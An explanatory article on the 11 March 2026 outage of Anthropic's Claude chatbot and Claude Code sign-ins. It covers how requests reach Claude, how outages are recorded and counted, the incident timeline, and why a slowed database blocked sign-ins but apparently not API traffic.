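# The Claude outage of 11 March 2026

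## How people reach Claude and how its outages are recorded

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to written instructions. The American company Anthropic makes the models and sells the products through which people use them, most of which also have Claude in their names. On 11 March 2026 the Claude chatbot failed or slowed for nearly three hours and many programmers could not sign in to Anthropic's coding tool, while requests from other companies' software went through as usual. To help explain this difference, this section describes the routes by which requests reach a model and how people outside Anthropic can tell that a route has broken.

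### The products

Most people reach Claude through Claude.ai, a chatbot that runs in web browsers and in desktop and phone apps. Claude Code is a coding agent that programmers start in a terminal (a text window for typing commands). It reads and edits files and runs commands, sending requests to a Claude model as it works. Other companies' software sends requests through the Claude API (application programming interface), which Anthropic also calls the Claude Developer Platform. The developers of that software manage their keys, bills and settings on a separate website, the Console.

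A paid Claude plan covers the web, desktop and mobile chatbot but not the API or the Console, according to Anthropic's *I have a paid Claude subscription (Pro, Max, Team, or Enterprise plans)*. Anthropic's *Can I have a Claude account and a Console account?* says that one person can hold both accounts under the same email address, but that the two work independently. Claude Code accepts either kind of account, a bare API key, or credentials from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which resell access to Claude and run their own identity checks.

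### The route of a request

Anthropic has published little about the inside of Claude.ai, so most of what follows on the chatbot is general practice among web applications.

When a user signs in, the server records a session and the browser stores a matching credential, usually a cookie, which it sends with every later request. When the user submits a message, an application server looks up the session, the account, the subscription plan and how much of the plan's allowance is left. It also fetches the earlier messages in the conversation, because a language model retains nothing between requests and the application must resend them each time. All of these records are typically stored in the application database. The server then sends the assembled text to the model servers, which run the model on specialised chips and return the reply piece by piece. The application displays the reply and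 saves it so that the user can return to the conversation later.

*Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026), Anthropic's postmortem for 11 March, reports that the company's "primary application database" slowed down after routine maintenance. Requests on Claude.ai then slowed or failed, and new and refreshed sign-ins stopped working for Claude Code and the Console. Claude.ai therefore depends on that database, as do sign-ins to the two developer products. The postmortem does not specify whether the database stores conversations or only accounts and sessions.

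The API request is much better documented, since customers have to write software that sends it. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, a developer needs a Console account and, ordinarily, an API key. Anthropic's *Authentication* defines the key as a static secret that the developer generates in the Console and the software sends with every request. When creating the key, the developer chooses when it expires, from presets of three hours to 30 days, a custom period or "Never". After that, nobody has to sign in. The software sends the text to api.anthropic.com with the key and the API version, and the reply's headers identify the organisation and usually the workspace to which the key belongs.

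Those headers imply that some system at Anthropic has matched the key to its owner. The company also refuses expired and disabled keys and limits requests per minute and monthly spending, all of which require stored records. The location of those records is not public. Large services commonly put such records in a separate database, or hold copies in fast memory near the servers that need them.

Both routes end at the model servers, which is consistent with Anthropic's status notices. On 8 November 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported errors on requests to one model, Claude Fable 5.1, that affected Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code over the same 14 minutes. Both routes also include checks of identity and usage limits, though with different credentials. Only the chatbot uses a browser session and a stored conversation, since an API customer's own software normally keeps track of the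 conversation.

### Signing in to Claude Code

Claude Code runs outside the browser, so it cannot use the browser's session directly. For subscribers it uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for an account without handling the password. The steps the user sees, described below, come from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. The exchange behind them comes from *Appendix G*, an outside analysis of the source code of version 2.1.88. Where that analysis leaves gaps, the description assumes usual OAuth practice.

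1. The user starts Claude Code, which opens a page on Anthropic's site in the browser. The user logs in there and approves the request.
2. The browser passes a one-time code back to Claude Code. If the hand-over fails, the user can copy the code from the browser and paste it into the terminal.
3. Claude Code sends the code to Anthropic's server and receives two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. A safeguard known as PKCE ties this step to the first one: the program must produce a secret that it generated before it opened the browser, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
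4. Claude Code presents the access token with each request to a model.
5. When the access token expires, Claude Code exchanges the refresh token for a new one in the background, and the user notices nothing.

How often step 5 happens matters a good deal in an outage, but Anthropic's sign-in documentation gives no lifetime for the ordinary access token. A troubleshooting guide from Inventive HQ (2026) calls it "short-lived" and the refresh token longer-lived. The one-hour lifetime on Anthropic's authentication page applies to a different scheme, for iPhone and Mac apps. If access tokens lasted eight hours and users had signed in at scattered times, a little over a third of the people at work would need a renewal during any three-hour period, compared with all of them if tokens lasted one hour.

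The refresh token may also expire. OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when, or whether, it should, according to Watson (2026). *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, Watson's draft, would let servers announce the expiration date. Each company therefore sets its own policy. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows a warning at startup once a login is within three days of expiring. If the stored login has expired and renewal fails, every model request fails until the user signs in again, so an unattended session stops making progress.

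Renewal can also fail when the login is valid, if the server that issues tokens does not respond. The user still sees an error message with instructions to sign in again, but this does not help because signing in also requires a working token server.

A subscriber can avoid frequent renewal by running the command "setup-token", which goes through the same browser approval once and prints a token that lasts a year. Anthropic intends it for scripts and automated build systems, where no one is present to click a button. The token requires a paid plan and allows only model requests, so features such as remote control of a session do not work with it. Claude Code does not save the token, so the user has to copy it and store it somewhere safe. A programmer can instead give Claude Code an API key, which needs no browser login. An approved key takes precedence over a subscription login, and the usage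 then goes on the API bill.

### Three records of an outage

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's servers, so they rely on the company's status page, complaints from users, and the results of automatic tests. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of failure data on web, cloud and gaming services from 2007 to 2024, similarly draws on status pages, user reports and counts of active users, because each source has its own bias.

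Anthropic publishes **the status page**, which lists its products as components and labels each one as operational, degraded performance, partial outage, major outage or maintenance. Anthropic posts notices during an incident and often adds the true start and end times afterwards, so readers can measure how long the first notice took to appear. On 11 March it appeared 27 minutes after the trouble began. For a fault on 16 November 2026 the delay was 17 minutes, going by the times Anthropic posted. A fault with Apple account sign-in, which mostly affected new users, had lasted nearly seven hours before the first notice on 14 November.

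Some faults may never appear on the official status page. StatusGator, a company that sells outage alerts, lists five problems it detected with the Console. Anthropic acknowledged three of them three to ten minutes later and did not acknowledge the other two. StatusGator has an interest in looking faster than the official page, and some of its detections could be false alarms. The page's list of affected products can also be incomplete. The 11 March notice names Claude.ai and Claude Code, and only the postmortem mentions sign-ins to the Console.

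**User reports** can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the provider's own logs. PortSwigger's *Minutes matter* traces Downdetector to this idea. Tom Sanders, a former journalist, and Sander van der Graaf founded the site in the Netherlands. It collects reports from visitors and "problem indicators from around the web", according to its owner, Ookla, on the website of the mobile operators' trade body GSMA.

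Downdetector counts reports in blocks of 15 minutes, according to Sim's *Downdetector*, a software company's guide to connecting to the site's data feed. Each block has a baseline, the average number of reports expected at that time of day, and the feed labels a service "success", "warning" or "danger". Users can also pick a type of problem, such as "Login" or "App crashing". With the default setting, a peak of 2,000 would mean 2,000 reports in 15 minutes. It would not show how many people were affected, because most people with a broken chatbot never file a report, and business software that calls the API generates none. The proportion of people who do report is unknown and surely varies with the hour and the amount of press coverage.

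Reports are also a poor guide to when an outage ended. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) found that user-reported failures on Downdetector lasted longer than the failures Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced for their cloud services. Part of that gap may come from the method. Each Downdetector page covered 23 hours and 45 minutes, and the researchers treated a failure as under way whenever reports exceeded the 75th percentile for that page. Up to about a quarter of any page, nearly six hours, could therefore count as failure, however short the real fault was. Newer data is hard to get because Downdetector blocked and throttled the collection for *Cloud Uptime Archive*, whose user reports from the site stop in December 2020.

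**Automatic probes** contact the service at fixed intervals and record whether it answers and how fast, so they don't depend on user complaints. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, runs billions of such measurements a day from points around the internet and argues that crowdsourced reports can be inaccurate. The company has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells the alternative, but the point is fair, since a user whose home connection has failed may well blame the chatbot.

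A simple probe tests only whether a site's address responds. IsAIDownNow's *Is Claude down right now?* (2026) contacts claude.ai every minute, and on 19 November it received a 403 refusal from the software that blocks bots. The site reasonably counted this as "reachable", because the address did respond. But a request that bot protection rejects in three milliseconds has probably never reached the application database, so the same check could keep reporting claude.ai as reachable even if nobody could sign in. A probe that logged in and sent a real message would detect that failure, but it needs an account, and each check costs the operator something.

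### Uptime arithmetic

Uptime is the share of a period in which a service worked. A 31-day month has 44,640 minutes, so a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 45 of them. Some contracts guarantee a percentage like this. Atlassian (2025), a software company, promises 99.9% a month to customers on its Premium plan and 99.95%, or about 22 minutes of downtime, to those on its Enterprise plan. A single outage of 2 hours 54 minutes, or 174 minutes, lowers the month's uptime to about 99.6%.

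That calculation treats every minute of the outage as lost, but official status pages often do not. The code Anthropic offers for reading its status page automatically shows that the page runs on Statuspage, an Atlassian product. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* defines downtime as the minutes of major outage plus 30% of the minutes of partial outage, divided by the minutes in the period. Uptime is the remainder. Degraded performance does not count as downtime, because Atlassian argues that a slow service is not technically down. The label an employee chooses for a failure can therefore affect the recorded uptime more than the failure's length does.

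| Label for a 174-minute failure | Minutes that count | Uptime for a 31-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Major outage | 174 | 99.61% |
| Partial outage | 52 | 99.88% |
| Degraded performance | 0 | 100% |

The provider can also edit past downtime, which Atlassian offers for correcting mistakes such as an incident that someone forgot to close. The discount for partial outages makes it hard to work out the hours of downtime from a published percentage. The 99.36% that Anthropic (2026) showed for Claude.ai over the 90 days to 26 August could mean 14 hours of major outage, 46 hours of partial outage, or some mixture.

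Other sites report very different uptime figures. On 23 October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* put Claude's 90-day uptime at 85.33%, with problems on 44 of those days. The period differs from Anthropic's and the figure combines several products, but the way APIStatus.watch counts downtime probably explains most of the gap. If each of the 44 days counts as 30% down, uptime is 1 − (44 × 0.3)/90, or 85.33%. Under that rule, a day with one typical incident, which APIStatus.watch put at 1 hour 11 minutes, would count as 7 hours 12 minutes of downtime.

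## What happened on 11 March 2026

The outage happened on a Wednesday and, according to Anthropic, lasted 2 hours 54 minutes, from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC. That was morning in California, late morning and lunchtime in New York, and afternoon or early evening in western Europe, so many people who use Claude for work were at their desks.

### From the first complaints to the postmortem

Anthropic posted eight notices on its status page that day and then a postmortem. StatusGator's *Claude outage analysis* (2026) adds when StatusGator's users began and stopped complaining.

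| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:56 | StatusGator receives its first user reports |
| 14:17 | The failure begins, according to the time Anthropic gave afterwards |
| 14:22 | StatusGator issues an alert |
| 14:44 | Anthropic posts its first notice: it is investigating |
| 14:47 | Anthropic adds that the fault affects logging in and out of Claude Code |
| 15:27 | Anthropic is still investigating |
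| 15:44 | Anthropic reports login failures and slow performance for some users, and an unaffected API |
| 17:11 | Errors return to their baseline, again according to the time Anthropic gave afterwards |
| 17:19 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the issue and is implementing a fix |
| 17:22 | Anthropic posts twice: it is still working on a fix; the fix is in place |
| 17:28 | Anthropic declares the incident resolved |
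| 17:47 | StatusGator receives its last user reports |
| 17:56 | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |

StatusGator's first reports came 21 minutes before Anthropic's start time. The earliest reports may have had nothing to do with the database, since any popular service gets a few complaints an hour from people with a bad connection or a forgotten password. Or the database may have been slow for some users before errors rose enough for Anthropic to count them. Knowing when the maintenance began would help settle this, but Anthropic has not said. IsDown, another company that sells outage alerts, put the first user reports 27 minutes before Anthropic's first notice. That is 14:17, the same as Anthropic's start time, though IsDown may have calculated the interval afterwards from Anthropic's figures.

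StatusGator says its alert came 22 minutes before Anthropic's first notice. Its article also advertises the alerts and does not say how many reports triggered this one. The claim is still credible because, by Anthropic's own times, the first notice came 27 minutes after the failure began. During those 27 minutes, about a sixth of the outage, the status page did not mention the failure.

The early notices gave little information. After the 14:47 notice about Claude Code, Anthropic posted nothing for 40 minutes and then repeated that it was investigating. Companies running their own software on the API had to wait until 15:44, an hour after the first notice, for Anthropic to confirm that the API was working. They still had some reason for caution. On 2 March Anthropic had given a similar assurance and found 76 minutes later that some API methods were failing, according to its *Elevated errors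 on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026).

Anthropic posted no notice for another 95 minutes. At 17:19, eight minutes after errors had returned to their baseline, it announced that it had identified the issue. It declared the incident over at 17:28.

The most likely reason for this odd order is that engineers found the cause some time before anyone updated the page. Status pages of this kind move an incident through set stages, from "investigating" to "identified", "monitoring" and "resolved", and an employee who clicked through the last three after the repair could produce this order. The database may instead have recovered without help, and engineers may have applied the fix to prevent a relapse. Either way, the 17:19 notice does not show how long the diagnosis took, which could have been anything from a few minutes to almost three hours.

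Accounts of the outage's length differ because they measure between different start and end points. IsDown gives 2.7 hours in a summary it labels as AI-generated, which matches the time from the first notice to the "resolved" notice. TechRadar's *Claude was down for many*, the fullest press account, puts the same interval at about two hours, which is three quarters of an hour too short. StatusGator's reports span 3 hours 51 minutes, and the last arrived 36 minutes after errors had subsided, perhaps from people who were slow to try again. Anthropic's 2 hours 54 minutes is the best figure for the failure itself, since only Anthropic can count the errors on its servers. However, that figure depends on what the company treated as a normal level of errors, which it has not published.

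### What users saw

Problems on Claude.ai ranged from delays to complete failure. Users told StatusGator that replies stalled, messages would not send and conversations disappeared, and many said the service partly responded before failing. IsDown also recorded failed file uploads and chats that would not open. A TechRadar writer with a free account waited a long time for each answer, then got an error with an option to retry. The writer's friend, who paid for Max 5x, one of Anthropic's more expensive plans, also got an error message, "Something went wrong".

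The conversations that disappeared were not necessarily deleted, because a conversation that the app cannot fetch from a slow database looks the same to the user as one that no longer exists. Anthropic did not address lost data in its postmortem.

Many programmers had trouble signing in. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, several people posted the same message from Claude Code: "OAuth error: timeout of 15000ms exceeded". Claude Code had asked Anthropic's server to complete the sign-in and had received no response within 15 seconds. Users could press Enter to retry. One commenter had been using Claude Code until it signed them out a few minutes earlier, and the timeout kept them from getting back in. Another, who was signing in through Google, got no further than the "Authorize" step. Others received error 500, a general code for a fault on the server.

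Some of the symptoms were misleading. When the TechRadar writer tried to sign in on another device, they got an error message about "delivery issues with some email providers". Anthropic mentioned no email fault in its notices or postmortem, so this may have been a stock message for any failure at that step. One Hacker News commenter noticed that the sign-in page's redirect to "localhost", the user's own computer, hung. The address was probably not the fault, because browsers normally use it to pass the one-time code to a program in the terminal.

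Several commenters found the status page still green while they could not sign in. One of them posted links to it and to Downdetector, which already showed the problem, and later edited the comment to add Anthropic's official incident.

Claude kept working for some people. One commenter was using both the chatbot and Claude Code without trouble, and another had worked all morning with no issues. A third had both the desktop app and Claude Code working after a run of sign-in errors earlier in the day, but complained that the service had been unreliable all week, especially around the start of American business hours. At TechRadar, editor-at-large Lance Ulanoff found the iPhone app "working just fine" while the writer's free account was still failing on the web. But the same writer also had trouble on mobile, and StatusGator's users reported that the mobile app would not connect. Access to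 Claude Code probably depended largely on timing, since a programmer whose access token remained valid that afternoon could have worked through the whole outage.

Location seems to have mattered less. StatusGator received reports from North America, Europe and Asia. IsDown reported that the desktop and web versions were unresponsive in the Upper Midwest of the United States, but that may only reflect where its users were.

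StatusGator and Anthropic disagree about whether the outage affected the API. StatusGator counts it among the affected parts, and its users reported "API errors" with the codes 401 and 502, but these errors don't necessarily contradict Anthropic. A server returns 401 when a request lacks valid credentials. A subscriber might well see this code in Claude Code if the access token had expired and the program could not renew it. A server returns 502 when it receives an invalid response from another server behind it, and Claude.ai's servers could have produced that error as easily as the API's. One Hacker News commenter wrote that "the API stopped and kicked the session out", which also sounds like a failed sign-in.

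Neither the Hacker News thread nor StatusGator's article contains a clear case from that day of a company's software failing while using a valid API key, which would be better evidence against Anthropic. The absence of such a case is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the thread was full of programmers, many of whom would have noticed a failure.

### How many reports Downdetector received

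The outage received little press coverage. TechRadar followed it live, and Windows Report published a short article, *Claude AI Down for Thousands Right Now, Anthropic Confirms Outage* (2026). Both relied on the status page and Downdetector, and neither quoted anyone at Anthropic. No major news organisation appears to have published its own account.

TechRadar and Windows Report cited roughly 1,400 to 1,700 Downdetector reports, while GV Wire, a local news site in Fresno, California, cited more than 10,000. The smaller figures could be counts for a short interval and the larger one a running total.

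TechRadar's successive readings support the first half of that explanation. Its writer saw over 1,400 reports at 10:29 in the morning, New York time, then 1,387 at 11:33, and later a little over 900, before Anthropic announced a fix. A running total cannot fall, so these must be counts for a limited period, presumably Downdetector's usual 15-minute blocks. (TechRadar converts 10:29 to "3.29am GMT", which is wrong. New York was four hours behind UTC that week, so the correct time is 14:29, twelve minutes after the failure began.)

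Windows Report's figure of more than 1,700 fits the same series. The article includes Anthropic's 15:44 notice, so reports may have climbed again after TechRadar's 15:33 UTC reading, though the figure may also predate the notice. If 1,700 were a running total, Downdetector would have received only about 300 reports in the hour or so after 14:29, when the service was still failing and TechRadar was seeing nearly 1,400 on the site.

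GV Wire's figure could also be a running total. If reports stayed near 1,400 per block from 14:17 to 15:33, they would have reached about 7,000 over those five or so blocks. The outage lasted another 98 minutes, or about six and a half blocks, so an average of 460 reports per block would have brought the total to 10,000. TechRadar's last reading was about twice that average. If reports had continued at 1,400 per block, the total would have passed 10,000 soon after 16:00.

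The 10,000 figure is much less plausible as the count for a single block. Reports would have had to jump to about seven times the level TechRadar saw and then fall back between its readings, yet at 15:33 its writer described them as only starting to drop slightly. Downdetector's block counts can easily be added into totals. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, for example, added up the reports for each day for one of its charts. GV Wire's figure is probably a total for the outage up to the time of writing, although it could also combine reports from Downdetector's separate sites for different countries.

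The peak of about 1,400 to 1,700 reports per block is safer than a running total for comparing this outage with others, because a running total grows with the length of the outage and depends on when a journalist looked. The peak still depends on the day of the week. In the same study, reports about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services almost vanished at weekends, either because the services failed less or because fewer people were using them for work. If lower use was the reason, the same fault in Claude on a Sunday would probably have drawn fewer reports, at least from people who use it for their jobs.

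### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic published a two-sentence postmortem 28 minutes after closing the incident. The company wrote that its main database had "severely degraded I/O performance following a routine maintenance operation", which caused "slow or failed requests" on Claude.ai and prevented "new or refreshed sign-ins" for Claude Code and the Console. It added that API traffic through the Claude Developer Platform was unaffected.

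I/O performance is the speed at which a database reads from and writes to storage. The database was therefore running, but very slowly, which fits the long waits, partial replies and timeouts that users described. The word "refreshed" explains why programmers who had signed in before the outage lost access during it.

Anthropic wrote that the slowdown came "following" the maintenance but did not say that the maintenance caused it. A causal link is still the natural reading, since the company would have had little reason to mention unrelated maintenance. It did not describe the maintenance or explain how engineers restored the database.

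Anthropic was also blunter in the postmortem than in its notices. At 15:44 it had written that some users "may be unable to log in", but afterwards it wrote that the slowdown had prevented new sign-ins, with no mention of "some". It is unclear whether every attempt failed, because a slow but working database might have let an occasional sign-in finish within the 15 seconds.

During the outage, several Hacker News users blamed AI-written code and mocked the idea that Anthropic's own tools write all of its software. Another pointed to a rush of new customers during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, citing an estimate from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb that daily users had risen by 180%. The postmortem supports neither theory but is too short to rule them out. Anthropic did not say whether AI was involved in planning or running the maintenance, and a database under heavy load has less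 spare capacity when maintenance goes wrong. The company appears to have made no further public statement about the outage.

The status page's list of affected services omits the Console, although Anthropic had included it on 2 March. A programmer with an API key could have bypassed the broken sign-in, but a subscriber who had no key and was not already signed in to the Console would have had great difficulty getting one, and would have found no explanation on the status page. If nobody marked the Console as down, its published uptime for March is also too high, because it excludes the nearly three hours in which developers could not sign in.

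## Why a slow database blocked sign-ins but not the API

A slow database keeps accepting work that it can't finish in time, which delays every server waiting for an answer. When a database stops completely, those servers usually get an error straight away and can switch to a spare. Anthropic confirmed only that storage was slow and that requests failed. The steps in between are inferred from queueing theory and from other companies' more detailed descriptions of similar failures.

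### From slow storage to a 15-second wait

An application server needs a database connection to run a query (a request to read or change records). Each open connection uses memory, so companies keep a limited pool of them for the application servers to share. A query occupies its connection until the answer arrives. When storage slows down, queries occupy their connections for longer, and eventually no connections are free for new queries.

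Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the number of connections in use:

busy connections = queries arriving per second × seconds each query holds a connection

Suppose a pool has 500 connections and receives 20,000 queries a second. (These figures are invented, since Anthropic has published none.) If each query takes 10 milliseconds, 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 connections are busy. At 25 milliseconds, all 500 are busy, but the pool can still just about keep up and users would hardly notice.

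If each query took 100 milliseconds, the arriving queries would need 2,000 connections, but the pool has only 500. Those 500 could complete 5,000 queries a second, so the backlog would grow by 15,000 a second and reach 75,000 after five seconds. A new query would then wait 75,000 ÷ 5,000 = 15 seconds, which is the limit in the sign-in error that Claude Code users reported, and sign-ins would fail.

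In a real system, a sign-in usually needs several queries in a row, so it would reach the limit sooner. Many systems also cap the queue and reject requests once it is full, so some users get an immediate error while others wait.

The order of the queue also matters. If the database runs the oldest query first and the wait exceeds 15 seconds, it works at full capacity but spends almost all its time answering sign-in attempts that have already timed out. One remedy is to serve the newest request first. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of overloaded language-model servers, includes this among its techniques.

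### How retries add load

Programs commonly retry requests that time out. This works well for a brief fault, but during an overload each retry adds to the queue that caused the timeout.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Each request times out after nine seconds, and the sender retries up to three times. For 200 seconds, requests arrive at 20 a second and fill the queue. The arrival rate then returns to 9.5, which the server could handle before, but the queue stays full for at least another 600 seconds.

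With 90 requests in the queue, a new one waits about nine seconds and times out. The sender may submit it four times in all, so 9.5 new requests a second can become as many as 38. Without retries, a queue of 100 would drain in a little over three minutes on average, because the server can handle 0.5 more requests per second than arrive. Cutting new requests to 8 a second also lets the simulated server recover quickly, which is why engineers sometimes turn users away to end an outage.

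Researchers call a failure metastable when it continues after its trigger has ended. The trigger may be extra work or lost capacity, according to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), and slow storage reduces capacity. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* reports that Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations, and that retries sustained more than half of them.

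The 11 March outage was probably not metastable. Anthropic gave one period, 14:17 to 17:11 UTC, for both the slow storage and its effects. Read literally, that means the errors ended when the storage recovered, without a long period of retries afterward. But the company may have used the times of the errors for both. Retries could also have added to the load during the outage.

Well-designed programs limit the damage by waiting longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff). Claude Code now makes up to ten such retries when a model request fails, according to Anthropic's error guide. On 11 March, users instead saw a sign-in error with a prompt to press Enter to retry, and impatient people don't wait longer after each failure.

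On 6 February 2025, a faulty database query cut off 3,700 customers of Clerk, a company that runs sign-in systems for other companies' apps. According to Clerk's *Postmortem* (2025), automatic retries then nearly overloaded the whole service and delayed everyone else for four minutes, until backoff spaced out the retries. Later that year, Clerk (2025) found that its servers, which each renewed their database connections every 15 minutes, had gradually become synchronised by pressure on the database. They eventually reconnected at the same moment and exhausted the connection pool.

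### How OpenAI protects a similar database

Seven weeks before the Claude outage, OpenAI published *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026), a detailed account of the database behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. The database runs on PostgreSQL, which is widely used and open source. A single primary server handles every write, and nearly 50 copies, called replicas, answer most of the reads. Anthropic has not said which database software it uses or how it arranges its servers, so the comparison shows only what a company of similar scale does.

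Several serious incidents at OpenAI followed the sequence above, though they usually began with a surge of work rather than the slow storage that triggered Anthropic's outage. Queries slowed, requests timed out, and retries added more load in what Zhang calls a "vicious cycle".

| Danger | OpenAI's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Queries use up the 5,000 connections that each server allows | A proxy called PgBouncer shares connections and cuts the average time to open one from 50 to 5 milliseconds |
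| Retries or a surge of costly queries overload the database | Limits on request rates at four layers, with the option to block a particular query |
| Many requests miss the same item in the cache at once | One request fetches the item while the others wait |
| A change to a table's structure takes too long | A five-second time limit, and a ban on changes that rewrite a whole table |
| One product's work slows another's | Separate database servers for different products and priorities |
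| The primary server fails | A continuously updated standby, ready to take over |

OpenAI's own figures for this system are 99.999% availability and one PostgreSQL incident of the highest severity in 12 months. The safeguards are standard engineering.

The standby might have helped less than expected on 11 March, because automatic switching often depends on a clear sign that the primary has failed. On 19 February, Clerk's automatic failover did not start because the database was "technically still online, just degraded" (Clerk, *Postmortem*, 2026). Engineers took 40 minutes from the first internal report to work this out, and another 13 to enable a different backup. If the maintenance involved table changes, the five-second limit on them seems more relevant, because it stops a change before it can do much harm.

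### Who needed the slow database

Zhang's distinction between reads and writes helps explain why sign-ins were so vulnerable. Reads can go to a replica or a cache, but writes have to go to the primary database. Starting or renewing a login usually requires a write because it creates a session record or a new refresh token.

Checking a token that is still valid takes much less work, and may not require a database query. A server can cryptographically sign a token when issuing it, and other servers can then verify the signature on their own. The code-hosting service GitHub (2026) has been introducing such "stateless" tokens to remove a database lookup from every request. Anthropic has not said whether Claude Code's tokens work this way. If they do, or if the API's servers keep their own copies of token records, a programmer with a valid token could have kept using Claude Code throughout the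 outage.

Clerk's February outage had the same split. Once engineers enabled the backup, which issued session tokens without the main servers, many people could use their apps again, but sign-in and account management stayed down until the database recovered.

Requests with API keys also need some checks. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie says that a request first reaches servers at the edge of the network, then API frontends that check quotas and decide whether to admit it, and finally the machines that run the model. If the frontends had needed the slow database for every request, API traffic would have failed along with the chatbot, so they must have had another source for the records used in these checks.

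GitHub lacked this separation on 9 February 2026, when an overloaded database cluster that held authentication and user records disrupted every service that relied on it. GitHub blamed poor isolation between critical components, among other things, and has since been splitting the cluster up. Anthropic's separation protected API keys but not sign-ins to Claude Code and the Console. A week after the Claude outage, sign-in trouble in Claude Code again accompanied errors on the chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026), so the two products probably still shared something.

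How many Claude Code users lost access depends on how long an access token lasts, which Anthropic has not documented. If expiry times are evenly spread, the share of users who needed a renewal during the outage is the length of the outage divided by the token lifetime. If tokens last eight hours, about 36% of users would have needed a renewal during the 174-minute outage (174 ÷ 480).

Documents for Clawdbot, a separate program that can reuse Claude Code's stored login, give different figures for the actual lifetime. A table in Clawdbot's *docs* puts it at about 24 hours, which would reduce the share to 12%. Paclt's *fix(auth): enable OAuth refresh for Claude CLI credentials* puts it at "a few hours". If that means four hours, the share rises to about 73%.

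Expiry times were probably not evenly spread either, since people start work at similar hours. Assuming eight-hour tokens again, a programmer in New York who signed in at 9:00 that morning (13:00 UTC) would have had a valid token until long after the outage. One in Paris who signed in at 8:30 would have lost access at 16:30 (15:30 UTC), in the middle of it. A Californian who started work at 8:00 with a token that had expired overnight would have needed a renewal immediately. Nobody has published data to test this pattern, but it could help explain why some people worked normally while others could do nothing.

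### Whether the API also failed

Anthropic said that API traffic was unaffected. This seems to conflict with the 401 and 502 errors in StatusGator's user reports, and with complaints of sessions that ended abruptly. Expired tokens in Claude Code could explain the 401s and the dropped sessions, and Anthropic's documentation supports this explanation.

Claude Code requests model replies from the Claude API, as customers' own software does. According to Anthropic's error guide, an expired-token message means that automatic renewal failed during the session and the API then rejected a request.

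A failed token renewal can produce a message that looks like an API failure even when the API is working correctly. In *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a Claude subscriber copied out the full error, which begins "Failed to authenticate. API Error: 401" and includes a notice that the OAuth token has expired. The post concerns a different program and a recurring problem unrelated to the outage, but a subscriber who saw that message on 11 March could reasonably have reported that the API was down.

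A 401 can also come with the message "Invalid authentication credentials", which, according to Anthropic's guide, points to a revoked credential or a disabled account. StatusGator gave only the error number, so its reports can't be sorted by cause. But tokens expiring while renewal was failing is a much more likely explanation than many accounts being disabled at once.

The 502 errors are consistent with Anthropic's account if they came from the chatbot or the sign-in system, but not if they came from the API. The error code alone doesn't show where they came from.

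Whether the API counts as "unaffected" may also depend on how Anthropic measures errors. Monitoring systems commonly count codes from 500 up as the provider's faults and codes in the 400s as the customer's mistakes. If Anthropic counts this way, the API's error rate could have looked normal despite thousands of rejected tokens. Clerk had a related problem on 10 March, when its overloaded servers returned 429 (too many requests) where a 500 would have been accurate. Clerk has promised to fix this so that customers' software can identify the fault.

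Anthropic's statement is probably right about software that used API keys, and the 401 errors probably came largely from Claude Code subscribers whose tokens could not be renewed. Logs of requests that failed despite a valid API key or one of the year-long tokens that Claude Code can generate would be evidence against this, because neither credential needed renewing that afternoon. No such logs appear to be public.

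### What the maintenance might have been

Anthropic did not name the maintenance operation. Several routine operations can slow a database's storage or make the database read from it far more than usual.

One possible cause is a switch to another database server. A database keeps its most-used data in memory, and a server that has just taken over may have little of that data loaded. If the share of reads that go to storage rises from 1% to 10%, storage has to handle ten times as many reads. The load falls as memory fills up again, so a slowdown of nearly three hours would be long for this cause alone.

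Rebuilding an index (the sorted structure that lets a database find records without scanning a whole table) involves reading the table and writing a new index. Some changes to a table's design require the database to rewrite every row, so OpenAI forbids them. On a large table, either job can take hours and compete with users' queries the whole time.

Cloud providers also limit how many operations a storage volume can perform each second. If a backup or copying job uses up that allowance, the provider throttles the volume and everything on it slows down. Engineers then have to stop the job, buy more capacity or wait.

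A database may also slow down because its statistics about its own contents are wrong. Before PostgreSQL chooses how to run a query, it estimates how many rows will match, using statistics from a sample of the table. On 19 February, a routine update of these statistics at Clerk sampled a column that was 99.9996% empty and found only empty values. PostgreSQL therefore planned for a query to match no rows when more than 17,000 matched. The query ran so often that it used nearly all the database's resources, and Clerk refused over 95% of its traffic. Engineers first suspected one customer's burst of requests, which turned out to be retries set off by the fault. They found the cause after 70 minutes and fixed it by running the update again.

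The closest parallel is an outage at Clerk on 10 March, the day before the Claude outage. According to Clerk's *Postmortem* (2026), Google was moving the running virtual machine that hosted Clerk's database to other hardware, which it does routinely and without advance notice to Clerk. This time the move sharply increased disk delays. Queries then held their locks on records for longer and blocked one another, and most requests for session tokens failed, although the database's processor load was normal. Sending reads to the replicas did not help, and service returned when the move finished, 26 minutes after the first alert.

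Both cases involved routine maintenance, slow storage and failed session tokens, but nothing connects the two. Anthropic has not said who hosts its database, its outage lasted more than six times as long, and the similarities may only reflect how databases tend to fail. Clerk's case is better evidence of how little warning a company may get, because its engineers saw no obvious cause at first and learned of the move from Google.

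### The theory that AI-written code was to blame

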